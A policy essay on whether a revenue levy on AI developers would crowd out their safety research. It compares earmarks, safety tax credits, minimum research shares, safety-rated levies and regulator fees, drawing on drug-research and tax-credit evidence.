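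Temporary access can help, but the developer still controls it. The METR and Redwood investigators planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of records only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. A levy could pay for many more investigators without giving any of them access.

Secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to replace a developer's safety research, even when they have the skills and the models. According to the closed-door essay, they have to guess what developers are working on. They may repeat work that a developer finished a year ago, or avoid an obvious question because they assume a developer is already answering it. If a levy led the developer to drop that question quietly, outsiders would not know to take it up.

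### Waiting for someone else to pay

When everyone can use a result, each developer would rather someone else paid for it. Suppose a safety method costs $10 million to develop and would be worth $4 million to each of four developers. Together they would gain $16 million, but none would spend $10 million to gain $4 million. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) predicts that exploratory safety research will suffer from this problem, because the whole cost comes at the start and much of the benefit goes to others.

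A developer with enough at stake may pay for the research anyway. Blomquist and colleagues use the economist Mancur Olson's term "privileged group" for cases in which someone gains enough from a shared benefit to provide it alone. If the largest of the four developers expected $10.2 million of extra revenue from the method, it would fund the work and the others would benefit for free. A 3% revenue levy would reduce its gain to about $9.9 million, which is less than the method costs, so none of the four would get it. Few projects will be this close to breaking even.

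The closest empirical evidence comes from countries, which share the benefits of drug research much as AI developers share the benefits of published safety research. Dubois cites a study by Kyle and colleagues (2017) of government spending on research into particular diseases. When the United States increased its funding for a disease by 10%, other governments reduced theirs by 2% to 3%.

Countries behave similarly when they pay for the finished drugs. Egan and Philipson (2013) studied 26 developed countries from 1996 to 2010 and found that they paid less when others paid more. Pertile and colleagues (2018) found the same for 70 cancer drugs, but only among countries with a large share of the market. Small countries tried to get the lowest price, presumably because what they paid would not affect the number of drugs that companies developed.

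Dubois's new estimates suggest why this is tempting. A 1% rise in expected US revenue increases the number of new drugs by roughly 0.4% to 0.6%. The same rise in Europe adds at most about 0.15%, and the estimates for the rest of the world are too uncertain to show any effect. A European government that bargains hard therefore saves money today and gives up very few future drugs.

This evidence is a little reassuring about a levy. If others spend less when one funder spends more, they may also spend more when it cuts back. The National Institutes of Health provides about half of the world's public funding for medical research, so if other governments responded equally in both directions, they would replace perhaps 20 to 30 cents of each dollar that the United States withdrew. If AI developers responded similarly, most of the lost safety research would not be replaced. They might replace even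 less, because they compete for sales and governments funding medical research do not. A developer trying to catch up with its rivals might not replace any.

Free-riding also requires the results to be public. When developers keep their methods secret, none can rely on another's work, and each has to build its own safety team. The closed-door essay counts this as a possible advantage, because a team that develops a method itself may apply it better, and the money it uses isn't available for capability research. But if four developers each spend $10 million in secret on the same method, they spend $40 million on knowledge that could have cost $10 million. If a levy led one of them to stop, spending on the method would fall by a quarter. The other three would still have the method, but the fourth would be selling a model without it, and its customers would have no way of knowing.

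## Can a levy be designed to raise safety investment?

A developer that pays a plain levy decides for itself what to cut, and it may cut safety research. A government could instead design the levy to encourage or fund safety research. The table compares five ways to do this.

| Design | How it works | Proposal or precedent | How a developer could get round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earmark | The government spends the proceeds on outside safety research | US fuel taxes, which pay for highways | Cut its own research, or deny outsiders access to its models |
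| Safety credit | The developer owes less if it spends more on safety | A proposed 25% federal tax credit | Relabel other work as safety |
| Minimum share | The developer must spend a set share of its research budget on safety | OpenAI's voluntary 20% pledge | Relabel, or move other research out of the budget |
| Safety-rated levy | The rate falls when models do well in safety tests | Proposed tax reductions for systems that meet benchmarks | Train models to pass the tests |
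| Regulator fee | Developers pay for the agency that supervises them | Tobacco companies' fees for their own regulation | Lobby for a small, weak agency |

### A credit for extra safety spending

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, has proposed a 25% tax credit for "AI security research", which covers eight areas, including alignment, protection against attacks, data privacy and bias. To claim the credit, a developer would have to spend more on this research than it did the year before, publish its findings (minus sensitive details) and keep a public plan for managing the risks of its models. The credit would expire after ten years. According to Axios' *Tech advocates push AI tax incentive in reconciliation* (2025), ARI pressed Republicans to include the credit in that year's budget reconciliation bill, but Congress passed the bill without it.

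The rule about the previous year could decide only whether a developer qualifies for the credit, or it could also limit the credit to the increase in spending. In *AI Security Tax Incentives*, Haykel explains the plan for ARI with a hypothetical developer that spends $40 million on qualifying research and gets 25% of the whole amount, or $10 million, which fits the first reading. On that reading, a developer that raised its spending from $39 million to $40 million would receive $10 million for $1 million of new research. If the credit covered only the increase, it would receive $250,000. Haykel also describes the $10 million as income on which the developer pays no tax, which would save it only $2.1 million at the 21% federal rate.

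Rewarding only increases in safety spending wastes less public money, but the reward is tiny if the baseline is always the previous year's spending. Suppose a developer starts a research programme that costs $1 million a year for ten years, and the rest of its safety spending stays the same. Its total spending exceeds the previous year's only in the programme's first year, so it collects $250,000 towards a cost of $10 million. With a fixed baseline, it would collect $250,000 every year.

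The hypothetical developer owes a levy of $1.5 billion a year and already spends $1.5 billion on safety. The government fixes the baseline at the developer's current safety spending and offers a 50% credit for anything above it. If the developer spends an extra $200 million on safety, its levy falls by $100 million, so the extra research costs it $100 million, ignoring ordinary tax deductions.

But half of the $200 million might be existing work under a new name, such as training with human feedback that the developer previously booked as product development. The levy still falls by $100 million, which covers the whole cost of the new research.

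| $ million | All new | Half relabelled | All relabelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra safety spending the developer reports | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| New research | 200 | 100 | 0 |
| Reduction in the levy | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Net cost to the developer | 100 | 0 | −100 |

The public gives up 50 cents for each dollar of new research in the first case and a full dollar in the second. In the third, the developer makes $100 million by changing its accounts.

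Relabelling also turns a safety credit into a general subsidy, which may do harm. Jensen and colleagues found in their race model that subsidising a developer much more safety-conscious than its rivals often makes the outcome safer, but subsidising one that is only somewhat more safety-conscious can often make it less safe.

With a fixed baseline, a fast-growing developer can earn the credit without giving safety a larger share of its research budget, even if it reports its spending honestly. If the developer's research budget doubled to $60 billion and safety kept its 5% share, safety spending would reach $3 billion and earn a credit of $750 million. Setting the baseline at 5% of each year's research budget would solve this, but it would give developers a reason to understate their total research spending.

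A credit also does little to encourage research that brings the developer little benefit. A 50% credit lowers the cost of a $10 million project to $5 million. A developer will then fund the project if it expects to gain $6 million, but not if it expects to gain $1 million, however much the project would protect everyone else. The credit therefore works best for safety research that nearly pays for itself, although the case for public support is strongest for research that returns much less to the developer.

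### What earlier research credits achieved

The best-known precedent is the American tax credit for orphan drugs, which treat diseases too rare to attract much private investment. Under a 1983 law, companies could claim half the cost of testing these drugs in patients. The law professors Eyal and Arbel modeled an AI safety credit on it in *Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future* (2025). In *Catalytic Regulation* (2026), Arbel argues that drug companies already had plenty of money and that the credit changed where they spent the next dollar. This argument fits the case of OpenAI's Superalignment team, which went short of computing power while the company was rapidly acquiring more.

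It is uncertain how much new research the orphan drug credit produced. RAPS's *GOP tax reform bill would repeal orphan drug research* cites a 2015 estimate by the accountants Ernst & Young that 67 orphan drugs, a third of the total over 30 years, would probably not exist without the credit. The biotechnology industry's lobby group, BIO, collaborated on the estimate and wanted to keep the credit. Even on these figures, companies would have developed the other two thirds anyway, and the credit had no baseline to exclude spending on those drugs.

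*Market Incentives and Pharmaceutical Innovation* (Yin, 2008) found that the 1983 Orphan Drug Act led to a lasting increase in new trials for the more common of the rare diseases. The response was much more limited for the rarest, presumably because a successful drug would still have had few buyers. This suggests that a similar tax credit may do little for safety research that has no buyers. The law also gave companies seven years of exclusive sales, so the tax credit may not explain the whole increase in trials.

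Companies could also claim the credit for testing an already successful drug against a rare disease. *Senate Tax Plan Seeks to Reform, Rather Than Repeal, Orphan Drug Tax* (Brennan, 2017) reports a proposal to restrict this for drugs approved for conditions affecting more than 200,000 Americans. The trials were real and might help patients, so this was not strictly relabelling, but a company with a bestselling drug needs less help than one developing a drug from scratch.

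The orphan drug research credit was also becoming expensive. RAPS cites a forecast that its annual cost would rise from about $2.3 billion in 2017 to more than $15 billion in 2027. Congress then halved the rate to 25%, as Brennan (2017) reports in *Senate, House Agree to Cut Orphan Drug Research Credit in Half*.

General tax credits for research seem to increase it, but slowly. *Do R&D Tax Credits Work?* (Bloom, Griffith and Van Reenen, 2002) covered nine rich countries from 1979 to 1997 and found that when the cost of research fell by 10%, companies did about 1% more research at first and nearly 10% more in the long run. AI developers may adjust faster than most firms, but a credit that took a decade to have its full effect could miss the period when safety research matters most.

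The clearest evidence of relabelling comes from China, which gave large tax cuts to firms that reported research spending above a set share of sales. In *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021) found that firms' other administrative costs dropped sharply at the threshold, which suggests that firms had relabelled some of these costs as research. They estimated that relabelling made up about 24% of reported research. If 24% of the hypothetical developer's extra $200 million were relabelled work, the public would pay about 66 cents for each dollar of new research. The share could easily be higher for AI safety, because people disagree about what counts as safety research.

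Arbel considers relabelling a serious objection and wants audits to prevent it, but doubts that developers would use elaborate schemes to divert modest safety subsidies into capability research. Arbel's reasons are that developers already have strong reasons to invest in capabilities and that getting caught would hurt their reputations. But relabelling doesn't require an elaborate scheme, and the hypothetical developer saves $50 million for every $100 million of planned work that it renames as safety research.

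### The rest of Arbel and Eyal's plan

The 2025 plan adds three measures to the research credit. Narotzki, a tax scholar who reviewed it, describes them in some detail.

Customers would get a tax credit for buying AI systems that met safety standards, much as buyers of efficient appliances have done. Arbel gives 10% per token as an example. Foreign developers would also have to meet the standards if they wanted American customers to get the credit, so it could influence companies that American regulators cannot easily reach. But at that rate, if all $50 billion of the hypothetical developer's sales qualified, the credit would cost $5 billion a year, more than three times what the levy raises. It would also make AI cheaper and so increase its use, which a government worried about AI risk may not want.

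Developers that failed to meet safety standards would pay rising tax surcharges, and a developer whose system caused a serious failure would have to repay its earlier tax benefits. The revenue would go to independent safety research and better safety tests. This is an unreliable way to pay researchers because the fund would stay empty until something went wrong.

In the published version, *Racing to Safety* (2026), Eyal-Cohen and Arbel reduce the four measures to three and would fund public safety work by recapturing tax benefits from unsafe developers. On that description, a developer that had never claimed the benefits would have nothing to give back. They argue that tax incentives can make safety research profitable without making capability research unprofitable, which they think suits a government determined to win an AI race with China. Anyone who wants a levy to slow capability research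 would count leaving it profitable as a drawback.

A safety-rated levy would resemble the consumer credit, except that the developer would get the money. Faivre and Cen discuss lower taxes for firms whose systems do well on benchmarks for safety, fairness or privacy, but warn that a firm might pass the formal test without changing the underlying risk much. If passing cut the hypothetical developer's rate from 3% to 2%, the developer would save $500 million a year, enough to pay for a lot of training aimed only at passing the test.

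Arbel mentions a more awkward problem, which is that scores on many safety benchmarks correlate closely with a model's general capability. A levy based on such benchmarks would charge the lowest rate to developers of the most capable models, and a developer could earn the discount through research that makes its models more capable, which is the research that worries people.

### When developers and regulators disagree about risk

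Economists usually recommend taxing harmful activities according to the harm they cause. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, show why this can fail for AI. In their model, a developer can test a system on a limited number of people before deciding whether to release it to everyone, and the developer is more optimistic about the risks than the rest of society.

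Suppose a full release would earn the developer $10 billion but might cause $200 billion of harm to other people. The regulator puts the chance of that harm at 10%, so it expects $20 billion of harm on average and would rather keep the system off the market. The developer puts the chance at 1%. If the government taxes harm only after it happens, the developer expects to pay $2 billion and releases the system.

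Limited liability makes this worse. If the government could collect at most $50 billion, even a developer that accepted the 10% figure would expect to pay only $5 billion and would still release the system.

The government could charge the $20 billion in advance, which would stop the release, but the trial would still be a problem. An optimistic developer expects good results, so it sees more value in the trial and wants to include more people than the regulator would. To correct for this, the government would have to tax optimistic developers more heavily. But it cannot observe what a developer believes, so any developer could lower its tax by pretending to be worried.

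Guerreiro and colleagues propose that the regulator set the size of the trial directly and then use the results to approve the system or withdraw it. In their model, this gives the best possible outcome even with limited liability, and the regulator does not need to know what the developer thinks. Their conclusion was less confident in an earlier version of the paper (2023), because developers in that version's model also chose how far to push the technology and could still choose badly.

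The result assumes that society's estimate of the risk is correct, but a real regulator could overestimate or underestimate it. The model also concerns trials and releases, not research budgets. The result is still a good reason not to rely on the rate of a levy to keep dangerous systems off the market. Funding safety research is easier, because the government doesn't need to know the expected harm from each system.

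### A minimum share of research

Suppose a law required every large developer to spend at least 6% of its research budget on safety. The hypothetical developer, which spends 5% of $30 billion, would have to spend an extra $300 million without any public money towards it. A minimum of one third of the budget, the share Bengio and colleagues called for, would instead require an extra $8.5 billion. Unlike a fixed baseline, a minimum share rises in dollar terms as the budget grows.

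The developer could also comply without doing any new research. Its present $1.5 billion would be 6% of a $25 billion research budget, so it would only have to move $5 billion of other work out of its budget, perhaps by calling it product development or handing it to a foreign subsidiary. A developer that already spent 8% might come to regard 6% as enough.

OpenAI's 20% pledge was a vague and voluntary version of this rule. A law could improve on it by defining the budget and requiring audited figures every year. American health insurers have been subject to a similar rule since 2011. They must spend at least 80% or 85% of premiums, depending on the market, on medical care and improving its quality, and refund customers if they spend less. Safety spending would be harder to audit, because a hospital bill is fairly easy to check, while deciding whether an experiment was about safety or capability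 takes expertise and judgement.

A levy could work like the refund. A developer that spent $100 million less than its required minimum on safety would pay $100 million into a fund for outside safety research. It would save nothing by underspending, but it could still save money by relabelling other spending as safety spending.

### Paying outsiders

With an earmark, the government chooses the projects, so the developer has nothing to relabel. Faivre and Cen give two precedents besides the highway fund's fuel taxes. California raised tobacco taxes after a 2016 ballot measure and spent part of the money on preventing tobacco use in schools, and tobacco companies pay fees towards their own regulation. A legislature can also get around an earmark, by giving researchers $100 million from the levy and cutting their existing budget by the same amount.

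The credit in the worked example cost the public $100 million. Grants to universities and nonprofits would add $100 million of research for the same money. That falls to about $75 million if developers cut their own research by 25 cents for each public dollar, roughly what the medical research figures suggest. The credit adds $200 million if all the reported research is new and $100 million if half of it is. Grants are therefore the better choice once more than half of the reported research is relabelled, assuming that developers don't cut back and that a dollar of research does as much good outside a company as inside.

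The comparison also depends on whether outside researchers have access to developers' unreleased models. If they could study only public models and their research did half as much good per dollar as a developer's own, the credit would remain the better choice until relabelling passed 75%. But some outside research is worth more than a developer's own, particularly research on questions that the developer would rather avoid. A government could also make access a condition of the credit, so that a developer that wanted $100 million off its levy would have to let publicly funded researchers examine its unreleased models.

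Universities and nonprofits could not absorb very large sums quickly. The field had about 600 full-time technical safety researchers in the 2025 count, including those at developers. A $100 million programme would come to about $165,000 per researcher, and the entire $1.5 billion levy to about $2.5 million. Some of that money could go on computing power, but much of the rest could not be spent until new researchers had been trained.

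### Paying for a regulator

The National Institute of Standards and Technology asked for $73 million for its AI work in 2027, according to Faivre and Cen, and the 2026 budget gave its Center for AI Standards and Innovation no more than $10 million. Less than 0.15% of the hypothetical developer's revenue would cover the $73 million.

A supervision fee would pay for officials who could audit a safety credit, check a minimum share or run the trials that Guerreiro and colleagues recommend, though it would not directly oblige a developer to do more safety research. If the law gave these officials the right to examine unreleased models, they could also do work that no grant can currently fund.

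Developers would find it hard to avoid the fee, but they could try to weaken the agency. Faivre and Cen cite evidence that companies tend to pay lower effective tax rates when they lobby more, and expect AI firms to press for narrow definitions and exemptions. An agency that depended on the fees of four or five companies might also hesitate to put one of them out of business. Congress could reduce that risk by setting the agency's budget first and dividing the cost among whichever developers remained.

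### Who else wants the money?

Displaced workers have the most powerful supporters, including the sponsors of the main token tax bill. Ramzanali cites a poll for the campaign group Working Families Power in which 69% of working-class voters favoured taxing large corporations that replace workers with AI and using the money to support workers. Irwin and colleagues argue from within AI research that safety researchers have concentrated on dangerous capabilities and neglected threats to wages and the tax base.

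Other proposals would share the money more widely. Senator Bernie Sanders expects his fund to pay Americans more than $1,000 each, according to The New Republic's *Bernie Sanders Unveils Plan for Public Ownership of AI*. Polcz and Bearer-Friend (2026), in *An AI Tax Could Be the Great Equalizer America Needs*, also see a tax as the way to make the public a co-owner of AI. Faivre and Cen mention households near data centres, whose electricity and water bills may rise, and artists whose work developers used for training. Kritik Bakış's *The Case for Taxing AI* includes safety research, but as only one item on a list with grid upgrades, education technology, worker training, open-source models and mental health.

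The Tax Foundation prefers to help workers by reforming unemployment insurance and retraining rather than through a special tax on AI. It calls policies designed to slow AI adoption foolish.

The workers' claim is strong because they would bear a clear loss for other people's gain. The $1.5 billion levy could give 150,000 of them $10,000 each. Reserving 5% of it ($75 million) for safety research would mean 7,500 fewer payments. That is a real sacrifice, but $75 million would slightly exceed the national standards institute's entire AI funding request for 2027. A $100 million safety credit would mean 10,000 fewer payments and might fund no new research.

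Safety research and aid to displaced workers would also need the most money at different times. Safety research is most useful before developers build the systems it concerns, while mass unemployment, if it comes, will probably follow their wide use. A law could therefore reserve a fixed sum for safety research from the first year and let the workers' share grow with the proceeds. A fixed sum would also protect long research projects from swings in developers' revenue and spare researchers from competing for the money every year against groups with far more voters.
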